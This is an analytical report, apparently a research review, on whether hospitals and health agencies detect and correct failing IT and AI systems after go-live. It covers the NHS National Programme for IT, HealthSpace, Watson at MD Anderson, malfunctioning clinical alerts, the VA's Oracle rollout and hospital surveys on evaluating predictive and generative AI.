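In the same year, the British government launched the National Programme for IT to give every NHS patient in England an electronic record. The Department of Health signed five ten-year contracts, worth about £5 billion in total, with four companies. The companies were to install record systems by the end of 2007 at every NHS trust (trusts run hospitals and other services) and at most GP practices. Trusts trained their own staff and signed off each installation, but they had no contract with the companies, as the National Audit Office's *The National Programme for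 IT in the NHS* (2011) explains.

Hospital staff could see the problems. Robertson, Cresswell and colleagues (2010), in *Implementation and adoption of nationwide electronic health records in secondary care*, reported on five of the first trusts to take the new systems. An IT manager at one trust said that two groups had to approve a request for a fix, and the developers would then reply that they had already settled the contents of their next three monthly releases, which added another three months. A doctor at another trust said that its IT staff blamed the software supplier, the supplier blamed the company that held the contract, and that company blamed the trust.

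Sheikh, Cornford and colleagues (2011) published the final results after following 12 early adopters for two and a half years and conducting 431 interviews. The hospitals had no control over the budget, little information about the contracts and limited power to configure the software. Staff made their own corrections instead. Some left their identity cards in the computers to avoid logging in again, and others tricked the system when it demanded information that didn't fit the patient. Sheikh and colleagues warn that such workarounds could spoil the data and make it harder for managers to monitor activity. A hospital that cannot get its software changed may therefore find it harder to measure what the software is doing.

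The Department also had several warnings. The National Audit Office, which scrutinises public spending for Parliament, reported in 2006 that the record systems would be late. Two years later, in *The National Programme for IT in the NHS progress since 2006*, it still thought the original vision feasible, but four years behind schedule. In November 2009 the Department's own checks found 3,128 defects in Lorenzo, the system being developed for the North and Midlands, when the contract allowed 700. By May 2011 the auditors had concluded that the £2.7 billion spent so far on care records was not value for money.

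Some of the Department's other figures were much more flattering. In 2011 it reported that 91% of the functions of the hospital system for London and the South had been "proven to work". A function counted as proven once it worked in one setting, such as a single ward, at one NHS organisation. The auditors pointed out that the figure did not measure how much of the system hospitals had received or were using.

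Ministers and the Department could act, but doing so became expensive once hospitals depended on the software. In 2008 the Department ended its contract with Fujitsu, the supplier in the South, after ten months of failed negotiations. By then it had paid Fujitsu £71 million for installing a system called Millennium at eight hospital trusts. Switching Millennium off would have endangered patients, so the Department kept paying Fujitsu to run it. Fujitsu, no longer bound by the original terms, doubled its charges and received £80 million in the 12 months before BT took over. A buyer that wants to dismiss a supplier once a system is in use needs someone else who can keep it running.

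Local choice would not have spared hospital trusts in the South a bad decision, although a trust with its own contract might have found it easier to get out of one. The Department moved towards letting hospitals choose for themselves from 2009. When it surveyed the southern trusts about a replacement, the most popular choice was Lorenzo, which by March 2011 was running at 4 of the 97 hospital trusts due to receive it in the North and Midlands.

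One of the eight trusts with Millennium left the programme, and a mental health trust withdrew from testing Lorenzo in April 2011. By 2010 more than half of England's trusts had gained a more independent status, and some were choosing their own systems. One interviewee told Sheikh and colleagues that even these trusts had come under heavy pressure to stay in the programme.

The government closed the NHS National Programme for IT in stages. A health minister, Burns (2010), told Parliament in September 2010 that NHS organisations would take over leadership of IT development. A year later, about five years after the first published warning of delay, the government announced in *Dismantling the NHS National Programme for IT* that it would speed up the programme's closure. Ministers had abandoned a way of buying software, but Information Age reported that hospitals would keep using the systems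 they already had.

### HealthSpace

HealthSpace, a website where patients could keep their own health records, came out of the same national programme in 2007. *Adoption, non-adoption, and abandonment of a personal electronic health record* (Greenhalgh, Hinder and colleagues, 2010) is a three-year study of it. The Department assumed in its plans that between 5% and 10% of people over 16 would open an advanced account, which let them see a summary of their NHS record. By the end of October 2010, the NHS had invited 2,442,215 people, and 2,913 (0.12%) had opened an advanced account. The paper gives the percentage as 0.13%, which doesn't match its counts.

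Registration was a nuisance because patients had to download a form, take three proofs of identity to an office and wait for a code by post. But only 11,953 people downloaded the form, so even if all of them had finished, uptake would have been about half of one per cent. The researchers also persuaded 21 people to try the basic version, which anyone could open online. None of them entered any health data or intended to keep using it as it was.

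The people running HealthSpace locally repeatedly raised its low uptake at monthly meetings with Connecting for Health, the agency in charge, but they could not change the website themselves because the agency controlled the upgrades. The official risk assessment had considered that staff might receive more applications than they could process, but not that patients might not be interested.

The Department became more cautious. It rejected a £98 million plan to extend the site and later approved a smaller version, at a reported £18 million, for one year. But when the study came out in November 2010, the Department called it "a historical snapshot" and said development would continue, according to Digital Health's *Greenhalgh attacks HealthSpace response* (2010). HealthSpace closed in 2012, as *Characteristics of Innovators Adopting a National Personal Health Record in Portugal* notes. The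 project had people monitoring national figures and a regular meeting to discuss them, but apparently no agreed level of uptake at which somebody would have to stop or redesign the site.

### Watson at MD Anderson

Unlike English hospitals, MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had control over its contracts. In 2012 it began working with IBM on the Oncology Expert Advisor, a tool meant to use IBM's Watson software to analyse patients' records, advise on their care and match patients with clinical trials. The centre had spent $62.1 million by the time the University of Texas audited the project, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). Doctors never used the tool in ordinary care. Nobody had updated it to work with the centre's new record system, so it could not use current patient data, according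 to Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM*.

The university's audit, carried out in late 2016, found that the project had bypassed many of the usual checks. MacSurfer reports that Lynda Chin, who led the project, had set up the agreements with IBM and the consultancy PwC mostly without competitive bidding. The audit also states that the project "was not approved through established IT governance", as quoted in *MD Anderson IBM Watson* by the software company Databahn. Such approval gives people outside a project the chance to ask whether it is making progress, which mattered here because the project's leader had strong reasons to want it to continue.

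ITPro's *University of Texas pulls plug on IBM Big Data project* (2017) reported that the project was on hold indefinitely by February 2017. Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project* reported that the university was inviting bids from new partners and had not ruled out IBM. The audit dealt with costs and procurement, so it doesn't establish whether Watson's advice was good. The tool never reached routine use, so the case is better evidence about controlling a supplier than about monitoring AI after deployment.

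### Failure or correction?

| | Who chose it | Who could see problems | Who could stop it | Time from early signs of trouble to stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedars-Sinai | The hospital | Its doctors | The hospital | At most three months |
| National Programme | Department of Health | Trusts, auditors, researchers | Ministers and the Department | About five years |
| HealthSpace | Department of Health | Local project leads, patients | The Department | About four years |
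| Watson | The cancer centre | The project team, later the auditors | The cancer centre | Unclear, but the project ran for over four |

A decision to stop using a system counts as a correction only if it follows from evidence about how the system is working and comes soon enough to prevent much of the waste or harm. Cedars-Sinai's decision comes closest, although its evidence was mainly complaints. Its prestigious and expensive system was also a failed implementation by the usual measure of sustained use, since it lasted three months.

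HealthSpace was mostly a failure to correct, because patients had abandoned it, or never taken it up, long before the Department abandoned it. The Watson project looks like a failure to correct too, because the reported reasons for stopping it concern spending and contracts rather than results in patients.

In the National Programme, ending Fujitsu's contract and letting hospitals choose which parts of a system they wanted were real, though late, corrections. The final closure is harder to classify, because the government that took office in 2010 wanted to cut spending and give local NHS organisations more control. It might have broken up a centralised programme even if the programme had been running on time.

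### How the predictions fare

The best-supported prediction is that dependence on a supplier weakens an organisation's power to correct. Cedars-Sinai owned its software and stopped using it quickly, while English trusts waited months for small fixes. But the trusts depended on the Department as well as on the companies, and the effects of the two are hard to separate. The Watson project is also a reason not to overstate the importance of ownership, since MD Anderson held its own contracts and still spent four years on a tool it never used.

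The cases give little support to the idea that spare resources lead to better oversight. MD Anderson had plenty of money, which may only have allowed the project to go on for longer. The English programme often selected early adopters for their record with IT or their leadership, and gave many of them considerable extra support, but they still could not get their systems changed. Their experience is not a fair test of whether analysts help, because staff don't need an analyst to notice a frozen screen, as they might to notice that a predictive model is missing cases.

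A named owner seems to help only if that person is free to report bad news and someone else has to respond. HealthSpace's local leads reported bad news every month, but the agency they reported to carried on with the programme. Chin had far more authority, but her job was to make the project succeed. Neither arrangement put an independent person in charge of deciding whether the technology should continue.

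The evidence is mixed on whether people stop monitoring when it changes nothing. Sheikh and colleagues found that hospital staff sometimes lost interest in the National Programme when the contracts left no room for their ideas, but the HealthSpace leads seem to have kept raising the same problem. People may find it easier to keep reporting a number they receive anyway than to keep volunteering suggestions.

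The National Programme, which would be rated as complex in almost every NASSS domain, took the longest to stop. But four cases that also differ in size, country and ownership show very little about whether complexity caused the delay. They also leave largely untested the prediction that oversight fades when project funding ends, although the National Audit Office saw a similar danger in 2011. The government was about to abolish the regional bodies that oversaw the programme locally, and nobody had decided who would measure its benefits afterwards. Trusts were also due to take over support for the systems when the contracts expired in 2015–16, without knowing what this would cost them.

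### Systems that nobody abandons

All four projects are well known because they went wrong in public, so they cannot show how often organisations fail to correct their technology, or whether successful projects had the same weaknesses. Many hospitals may have depended on a supplier, skipped a governance step and still ended up with a system that worked.

Quiet failures are the more serious omission. A hospital that keeps a poor system running announces no closure and faces no audit, and its staff may have stopped complaining once they learned the workarounds. Some of the organisations still using Epic's original sepsis model in 2025 may be examples. Small corrections are just as easy to miss, because newspapers rarely report that a hospital changed an alert threshold after looking at its own data.

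Greenhalgh and colleagues point out a related bias in research. Studies of innovation tend to favour the innovation, and no established method existed for studying people who decline to use one. They had planned to interview patients who signed up for HealthSpace of their own accord, but found nobody willing and had to recruit people to try it. A fairer test of the ability to correct would follow every hospital that installed the same kind of system from the day it went live, including those where nothing newsworthy happened.

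## What did electronic record rollouts reveal about monitoring after go-live?

Electronic record systems are a fairer test than the abandoned projects. Thousands of hospitals installed similar software and nearly all of them kept it, so researchers can study hospitals where nothing newsworthy happened. Little of this software was AI, but hospitals deliver many AI tools through the same systems. A hospital that can't tell whether a simple drug warning still works is unlikely to do better with a predictive model.

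### Order entry in three children's hospitals

In the early 2000s the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh installed computerised order entry, the kind of software that Cedars-Sinai gave up. The installation took six days, according to Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005). Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005), in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, tested whether the software had reduced deaths. They compared 1,394 children who arrived from other hospitals in the 13 months before the change with 548 who did so in the five months after it. The death rate rose from 2.80% to 6.57%.

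Those percentages correspond to 39 deaths before and 36 after. (*Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, a critical 2006 letter by Schneider, Spooner and colleagues, gives the first number as 30, which doesn't match the percentage.) At the old rate, there would have been about 15 deaths among 548 transfers, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the 36.

The software is not the only possible explanation for the higher mortality. Carr and First (2014), in *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality*, note that doctors spent more time entering orders, and that drugs took longer to reach patients because they had been moved from the bedside to the hospital pharmacy. Where to keep drugs is a matter of hospital policy, and in the title of their letter, Schneider and colleagues blame such changes. The timing may also have mattered, because the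 five months studied after the rollout do not cover every season and include the first weeks, when staff were still learning the system. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, a review of hospitals that switched record systems, describes one health system where reports about the safety of children's medication rose fivefold and returned to normal within three months.

A children's hospital in Seattle installed similar software, but *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) found no association with higher mortality in its intensive care unit. Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford went live in November 2007, and its *Stanford/Packard Study Shows For First Time Decrease In Mortality* (2010) reported a 20% fall in mortality over 18 months. The study compared 17,432 discharges after the change with 80,063 before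 it, going back to 2001. The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 0.8% to 40%, so the true effect could have been close to nothing. With a baseline that long, anything else that improved over the decade would also be counted as an effect of the software. Becker's Hospital Review's *CPOE May Reduce Mortality Rates, Calif. Study Finds* mentions an earlier decline, after the hospital set up rapid response teams in 2005.

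These results fit the idea that the organisation matters more than the software, but they are weak evidence for it because the studies covered different patients. Pittsburgh counted transferred children, Seattle counted intensive care patients, and Stanford counted nearly everyone in the hospital. Stanford also went live almost two years after the Pittsburgh results came out. Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* reports that Stanford's staff drew heavily on the experience of children's hospitals already using the same basic Cerner system. The same article describes a team at one hospital who worked out why mortality had risen and reversed the increase.

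Electronic order entry probably helps on average. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, a meta-analysis that excluded studies of children, found about half as many medication errors with order entry as with paper. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients*, a wider review, collected 54 results on electronic records. Deaths fell significantly in 23, did not change significantly in 29 and rose in two. These results are a good reason to buy the software, but each hospital still has to check whether its own installation is working badly.

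Pittsburgh's figures suggest how quickly a hospital could detect a rise in deaths. If the deaths were spread evenly over the five months, about 14 transferred children would have died in the first two months, compared with six expected at the old rate. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. But someone would have had to count deaths in that group separately every month. Without a count, staff would have had to notice roughly one extra death a week in a hospital that treats very sick children.

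### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, a Harvard teaching hospital, had programmers who built its outpatient record system and specialists who maintained its alerts. The heart drug amiodarone often disturbs the thyroid, so one alert reminded doctors to order a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. In November 2009 the system's internal code for the drug changed from 40 to 7099, and nobody updated the alert.

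*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) explains why the fault was hard to see. Patients already on amiodarone kept the old code, so the alert kept working for them. Even a working alert would not have fired for new patients until they had taken the drug for a year. The fault therefore had no effect for the first year, and after that the number of alerts fell only gradually, as new patients replaced old ones.

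Adam Wright discovered the problem by chance in February 2013, more than three years after the code changed. He was demonstrating the system for a comparison of record software and had picked this alert as an example, but it failed to appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed it the next day. Wright and colleagues estimate that about 9,800 alerts had gone missing, or nearly 30% of the number they expected. The number of patients affected would be smaller, since one patient can trigger the same alert many times.

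The team then drew a graph of how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had fired, and looked for anything odd. They ended up investigating four faults:

| Alert | Cause | Estimated effect | Duration | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test | New drug code | 9,774 alerts missing | Over three years | A researcher, by chance |
| Lead test for two-year-olds | Accidental edit to the rule | 176,708 missing | 850 days | Researchers, from the graph |
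| Reminders of all kinds | Software upgrade | 859,182 extra | A few days | Users, immediately |
| Drugs to prevent clots in heart patients | Fault in a separate drug database | 69,592 extra | 19 days | Users, almost immediately |

Users complained about extra alerts but not about missing ones. The upgrade produced reminders to order a mammogram and a cervical smear for a healthy two-month-old boy, which any doctor would notice. Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children, but when the alert for them stopped, doctors simply saw one reminder fewer. We should expect such one-sided complaints when users appraise a system individually.

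The lead alert also shows how poor a hospital's own records of its software can be. Somebody had added two conditions to the rule, on the child's sex and smoking status, without specifying what either should match, and this stopped the alert from ever firing. The staff's log listed no changes to the rule since 2006. A fault in the automatic log had scrambled its history, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes. Someone had removed the conditions in 2011, also without recording it, and the alert was already working again when the researchers learned that it had failed.

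Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of a hospital's clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 said that their organisation had experienced at least one such malfunction, and 11 reported four or more a year. Twenty-four of the organisations had learned of malfunctions from users, while only six had found any by reviewing reports on how their alerts were performing. Nobody was totally confident of catching every malfunction before it reached users, and 18 were not very or not at all confident. The respondents were volunteers from a professional mailing list, and those who had experienced malfunctions may have been more likely to answer. But the survey could also have understated the problem, because respondents could report only the malfunctions they knew about.

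Later studies suggest that the Brigham was not unusual. Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, found similar patterns across organisations and record systems. Recurring causes included software upgrades and changes to codes. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, described nine more cases from a range of organisations, including alerts that failed to appear.

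This case qualifies the prediction that spare staff and analysts lead to better monitoring. The Brigham had plenty of both, and they helped a great deal once Wright had seen the fault, but they did not help anyone see it because nobody had the job of looking. Owning the software also helped only after the fault was seen, when the hospital could read its own source code, question the developers and repair the thyroid alert in a day. Wright and colleagues expect that a hospital with bought software would have to investigate with its supplier.

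Drawing the graphs took little expertise, and any hospital that can extract daily counts of its alerts could do it. A sudden stop like the lead alert's would stand out immediately, but a slow decline like the thyroid alert's is easier to mistake for ordinary variation. Testing the thyroid alert on a made-up patient whose record should trigger it would have exposed the fault on the first try.

### Testing with made-up patients

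The Leapfrog Group, an American patient safety organisation, runs a test of this kind in its annual hospital survey. A hospital enters fictional patients into its own record system, and a clinician orders drugs for them. Many of the orders would be dangerous for a real patient, such as a drug the patient is allergic to or a dose too high for failing kidneys. The clinician records whether the software gives a warning or blocks the order. The test also includes some harmless orders, and Leapfrog disqualifies hospitals that report too many warnings for those. Most hospitals finish the test in two or three hours.

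Classen, Holmgren and colleagues (2020), in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*, analysed ten years of tests of whether software at 2,314 hospitals caught dangerous orders. Almost all of the test cases came from real incidents in which patients had been injured or killed. The average hospital's software caught 53.9% of the dangerous orders in 2009 and 65.6% in 2018. By 2018, nearly all the systems caught drug allergies (98.4%), but they caught only a third of the orders for drugs that were unsafe given the patient's diagnosis.

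The choice of supplier accounted for only 9.9% of the variation in hospitals' scores. Adding a hospital's size, location, ownership, teaching status and membership of a larger system raised this to only 14.6%. Average scores ranged from 67.4% for hospitals using the best-performing supplier to 53.4% for those using the worst, but individual hospitals differed at least as much from one another. At least one hospital using each of the nine leading suppliers achieved a perfect score, so a low score usually reflects more than the limits of the product.

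The other 85% can't all be attributed to how well hospitals look after their software, because it also includes differences between versions of the same product, the particular drugs a hospital stocks and luck. Some hospitals may have switched warnings off to spare their staff false alarms. Classen and colleagues suggest that others leave certain errors for pharmacists to catch, though they point out that patients in the original incidents came to harm even with a pharmacist checking. Still, this evidence that buyers of the same software end up with very different protection is much stronger than the evidence from the three children's hospitals.

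Hospitals choose whether to take the test, and Classen and colleagues think those that do are probably more interested in safety than the rest, so results nationally may be worse. The rise in scores over time is harder to interpret because the number of hospitals taking part grew from 157 to 1,812, and the later ones may have differed from the earlier ones. The test also measures warnings rather than injuries, though an earlier study found about four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every 5% increase in the score.

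A small hospital can use fictional patients to test its electronic record without waiting for real cases. Even if it has too few sepsis cases to check its sepsis score, it can run a full set of drug orders in an afternoon. The test works because the correct response to each order is known in advance. The same method could show that a predictive model still runs and still gives the same answer for the same patient, but not whether its answers are right for the patients who actually come in.

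### The Veterans Affairs rollout

The VA began replacing its record system in 2017. Will (2026), in *Inside the bipartisan backlash to the $27 billion VA-Oracle EHRM contract*, counts this as the VA's fourth attempt to modernise its records. The new system comes from Cerner, which supplied the children's hospitals and which Oracle has since bought. It went live at the first VA hospital, in Spokane, Washington, in October 2020.

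When doctors in Spokane ordered a test, a referral or a follow-up appointment, the software sometimes could not match the order to a destination and put it in a holding queue. Staff did not know the queue existed, so nobody monitored it. Doctors thought their orders had gone through, and the receiving clinics did not know to expect them. The VA's inspector general reported in 2022 that thousands of orders had ended up in the queue and that patients had been harmed.

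As with the Brigham's thyroid alert, staff had to notice something that did not happen. A daily comparison of the orders doctors sent with the orders clinics received would have revealed the gap, and is not technically difficult. But it involves different departments and the hospital's supplier, so each can easily assume that it is someone else's job. This supports the prediction about named owners better than the MOVE! study did, although a person can hardly take charge of a queue that nobody has told them about.

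The VA stopped new installations for about three years to make improvements, while hospitals that already had the system kept using it. The pause kept known problems from spreading to more hospitals, but staff and patients at the first sites still had to deal with them during that work.

The VA resumed its rollout in 2026, adding 13 sites in six months to the six it had brought onto the system between October 2020 and March 2024. It plans to add 26 more in 2027, according to GAO's *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, testimony that Congress's auditors gave on 18 November 2026. VA officials told the auditors that four medical centres in Michigan were generally meeting their performance targets, which the officials took to mean that the centres could serve veterans about as well as before. This post-deployment monitoring is a clear improvement on an unwatched queue, but it covers only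 four of the 13 new sites, and the VA had not finished its survey of what users thought. The VA will also detect lost orders through its targets only if one of them measures such losses.

The VA had not fully carried out 11 of the 18 recommendations that GAO made between 2020 and 2025, and it still lacked a complete schedule for the project. Graham (2026), in *VA physicians’ and dentists’ association urges pause in new health record system*, reports that the association wants independent patient safety reviews, and problems fixed at the hospitals already using the system, before any more go live. Its members may also dislike the software for other reasons, as the doctors at Cedars-Sinai did, but an independent review would help show whether they are right about safety.

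The VA is becoming more dependent on Oracle. It has sought to extend the contract through 2031 (Graham, 2026, *VA seeks to extend its Oracle health record contract through 2031*), and every new site makes it harder to leave. The Department of Health in England found it hard to leave Fujitsu even though only eight hospital trusts used its system. *VA raised Oracle's contract cap to $27B* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that auditors still could not verify the VA's estimate that the whole programme will cost $56.5 billion.

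### What the subsidies paid for

Most American hospitals acquired electronic records with federal help. Under the HITECH Act of 2009, they could claim money for adopting certified software and showing "meaningful use" of it. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services to populations* reports that 98% of hospitals took part and received $21.8 billion in total. The rules rewarded required activities, such as collecting certain data or sending secure messages, but did not require better results for patients. Critics described the programme as box-ticking.

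By 2018, the rollout had put electronic records in 98.3% of hospitals, according to Healthcare IT News' *Critical access hospitals lag behind in advanced EHR use functions*. Critical access hospitals, a federal category of very small and mostly rural hospitals, were as likely to have them as other hospitals. But only 32% of critical access hospitals made advanced use of their data for analysis, compared with 64.5% of the others, and the gap had widened since 2014.

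The American Hospital Association's annual survey gives a more detailed picture. It asks whether hospitals use their electronic data in ten ways, which include monitoring patient safety, measuring the performance of individual units and checking whether staff follow clinical guidelines. In 2015 some 80.5% of hospitals had at least a basic record, but only 37.5% used the data in eight or more of these ways. ONC, the federal office for health IT, published averages for different types of hospital:

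| Average number of uses, out of ten | 2015 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical access hospitals | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Other hospitals | 6.2 | 7.5 |
| Part of a hospital system | 6.3 | 7.7 |
| Independent | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| For-profit | 3.4 | 7.2 |

Hospitals that belonged to a larger system made progress, while independent ones did not. This may be because small hospitals depend on a parent organisation for analysts, though hospitals in systems are probably also larger and richer. The supplier seems to matter too. Among hospitals using Epic's software, 91% measured the performance of individual units, compared with 29% of those using CPSI. Epic may provide better reporting tools, or it may sell mainly to hospitals that already employ people to use them.

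These figures give some support to both explanations for poor oversight, weak incentives and lack of capacity. Congress paid hospitals to adopt electronic records, and even many with few technical staff did so, so money can evidently overcome a shortage of capacity to install something. For-profit hospitals more than doubled their uses of data in two years, with nearly all of the increase in the first. They can hardly have trained enough analysts to explain this so quickly. Many belong to chains, so a decision at a few head offices, or a change in who filled in the survey, is more plausible. But critical access hospitals also had access to subsidies and still fell further behind in using the data, which takes staff time every week rather than a single large purchase.

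Doctors' practices had a similar problem. *Primary Care Practices’ Ability to Report Electronic Clinical Quality Measures*, a study of small and medium-sized practices, found that nearly all had certified electronic records but could not use them to track the quality of their care quickly. Producing the figures still took a great deal of time and effort, years after the practices had bought software that was supposed to do it.

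A hospital could report all ten uses without checking its software. The survey questions cover the performance of the hospital and its staff, not whether anyone tests the alerts. One of the ten uses is identifying high-risk patients with an algorithm or another tool, so a hospital that switched on a predictive model and never checked it afterwards would have gained a point.

Anzalone, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The digital divide in adoption and advanced use of electronic health records*, found that certified records were almost universal in both rural and urban hospitals by 2023. They also compared 16 more advanced functions, such as exchanging records with other hospitals, and found that the gap between rural and urban hospitals had narrowed for eight and widened for eight. The size of the gap depended heavily on what they counted. In 2022, when they counted every hospital that was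 at least testing electronic reports of disease cases to health authorities, rural hospitals were between 5 and 9 percentage points behind. In 2023, when they counted only hospitals that sent such reports directly from the record system, 71% of urban hospitals and 46% of rural ones qualified.

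## Which organisations check the AI they use today?

The American Hospital Association's yearly technology survey has covered AI since 2023. Hospitals report what kinds of AI they use, what share of their predictive models they have evaluated on local data and, since 2024, who is accountable for evaluating them. More than 2,000 non-federal hospitals have answered each year. The survey is the main national evidence on who checks AI, but one official answers for each hospital, and researchers have published quite different figures from the same answers.

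### Two ways to count the same answers

Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota led an early analysis of 2,425 hospitals in 2023 (summarised in McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning whether a tool works less well for some groups of patients.

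Federal officials later published much higher figures from the same survey. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, put the 2023 rates at 80% for accuracy and 73% for bias, but they counted every hospital that evaluated at least a few of its models. The rates were 63% and 44% when they counted only hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models, so Nong's team seems to have used the stricter count.

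The same choice produces two sets of figures for 2024, the first year in which hospitals also answered a question about checks after go-live:

| Hospitals using predictive AI, 2024 | Checked at least a few models | Checked all or most | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after go-live | 79% | 58% | 18% |

A hospital that has tested two of its ten models belongs in the first column but not the second. Its sepsis alert may be among the eight models it hasn't tested.

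Only about 3% of these hospitals seem to have answered that they monitored none of their models. Nearly all the others outside the first column did not know. Healthcare Dive reported only the figures in the first column, so its readers might conclude that a fifth of these hospitals never monitor their AI. Readers of *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of the field, might think it was two-fifths, because the review states that "only 58.1%" of hospitals monitored AI after implementation, without mentioning that this means all or most of their models.

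*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) gives another figure, 53%, for monitoring all or most models in 2024. It includes hospitals whose predictive models all run outside the record system, which Chang and colleagues left out. In both studies, about 41% of all hospitals used predictive models and reported monitoring all or most of them.

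Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that evaluated most of their models for accuracy rose by 8 percentage points, and the share that evaluated most of them for bias rose by 13. The share that evaluated at least a few models hardly changed. This may be because hospitals that already tested some of their models started testing more, although the two surveys did not have exactly the same respondents.

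### Which hospitals report checking

In 2023, hospitals were more likely to evaluate their predictive AI models if they had high operating margins, belonged to larger health systems or had developed some of their own models, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Nong's team thinks developing a model and testing one take similar skills. About a quarter of the hospitals using models got all of them from the company that supplied their electronic health record.

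Chang and colleagues break down the stricter count by type of hospital:

| Hospitals that checked all or most models | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | After go-live, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 38% |
| Part of a hospital system | 66% | 76% | 62% |
| Under 100 beds | 61% | 65% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 65% | 74% | 65% |
| Critical access | 59% | 59% | 47% |
| Leading record supplier | 69% | 80% | 63% |
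| Other record suppliers | 53% | 52% | 49% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% | 81% |

Membership of a hospital system made more difference than size. Monitoring after go-live differed by 24 points between system members and independent hospitals, and by 12 points between the largest and smallest hospitals. This fits the idea that a small hospital can oversee AI if a larger organisation lends it analysts and data. The wording of the question may also account for some of the 24-point gap. The question covers evaluations that used data from "your hospital or health system", so a rural member can answer yes if head office tested the model on patients in the city.

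Independent hospitals check their AI less, but they also use much less of it. In 2024, 37% of them used predictive models, compared with 86% of hospitals that belong to a system. Combined with the monitoring rates, these figures mean that about 23% of all independent hospitals used predictive AI without reporting that they monitored most of it, compared with about 33% of system members. A policy that helped only independent hospitals would therefore miss most of the hospitals with this problem.

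The evidence is mixed on whether hospitals that rely on a supplier check their models less. Hospitals that relied on models from their electronic health record company evaluated them less often in 2023. But customers of Epic, the leading record company, evaluated models more than other companies' customers. Epic's customers were also more likely to use models they had developed themselves (56% compared with 38% in 2024), so they may evaluate more because they have more technical staff. These findings don't test the prediction that depending on a supplier makes it harder to correct a model, because the survey had no question about whether a hospital had ever changed or withdrawn one.

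For-profit hospitals reported the best results in the table, but their results are also the least believable. They reported testing for accuracy and bias at the same rate, 85% in 2023 and 83% in 2024, while most other types of hospital reported far less testing for bias than for accuracy. The share of for-profit hospitals using self-developed models also fell from 83% to 43% in a single year, and hospitals are unlikely to have scrapped so many of their own models so quickly. A few people at chains' head offices may have answered for dozens of hospitals, which could also explain for-profit hospitals' sudden gains in data use. If so, the 222 for-profit hospitals in the 2024 sample provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

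Hospitals may also check administrative tools less than clinical ones. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* reports that hospitals were less likely to evaluate models for billing and outpatient follow-up. The survey can't show this directly, because each hospital gave a single answer about accuracy for all its models, so Nong's team could only compare hospitals that used a given kind of tool with those that did not.

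An example in the same article shows why administrative tools need checking. Clinicians at the University of California, San Francisco examined a scheduling tool in their record software that used characteristics such as ethnicity, body mass index and financial class to predict which patients would miss appointments. The tool double-booked those patients' slots, and if both patients turned up, each got less of the doctor's time. The health system decided against double-booking and offered flexible appointment times, video visits and help with transport or childcare. This correction depended on people being willing to ask how a scheduling tool might affect patients.

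### Generative AI

Everson and colleagues used the 2024 survey to find out whether hospitals that evaluated their predictive models were also quick to adopt generative AI, the kind that drafts notes and messages. About 31.5% of all hospitals already had generative AI built into their record system, and another 24.7% planned to within a year. The researchers counted how many of the three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring after go-live) each hospital carried out on most of its predictive models:

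| Checks on most predictive models | Share of hospitals using predictive AI | Already used generative AI | Planned to within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 28% | 19% |
| One | 10% | 61% | 18% |
| Two | 11% | 55% | 21% |
| All three | 47% | 40% | 40% |

Hospitals that did all three checks were slower to adopt generative AI than those that did one or two. Among hospitals that used generative AI or planned to within a year, those that did all three were 12 percentage points less likely to be using it already than those that did one, after adjusting for size, ownership, supplier and other characteristics. Everson and colleagues suggest that the hospitals that did all three had the skills to adopt generative AI but wanted better evidence first.

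The hospitals that did none of the checks were the slowest to adopt generative AI, so Everson and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that hospitals with weaker evaluation tended to adopt it early. The choice of supplier had a clearer effect. Hospitals that used predictive models from their electronic health record supplier were 22 percentage points more likely to have generative AI already, rather than just plan to, than those that used only other sources. Many hospitals may adopt AI when their supplier offers it, whether or not they are ready to test it.

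By 2025, more US hospitals used generative AI than predictive AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that of 2,203 hospitals, 81% used some kind of AI, 77% used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI. (The text once gives 66% for predictive AI, but that is the share using both kinds.) The paper describes the 77% as more than double the previous year's rate, but the 2024 rate counted only tools built into the record system. The equivalent rate for 2025 is 61%, just under double the 2024 rate.

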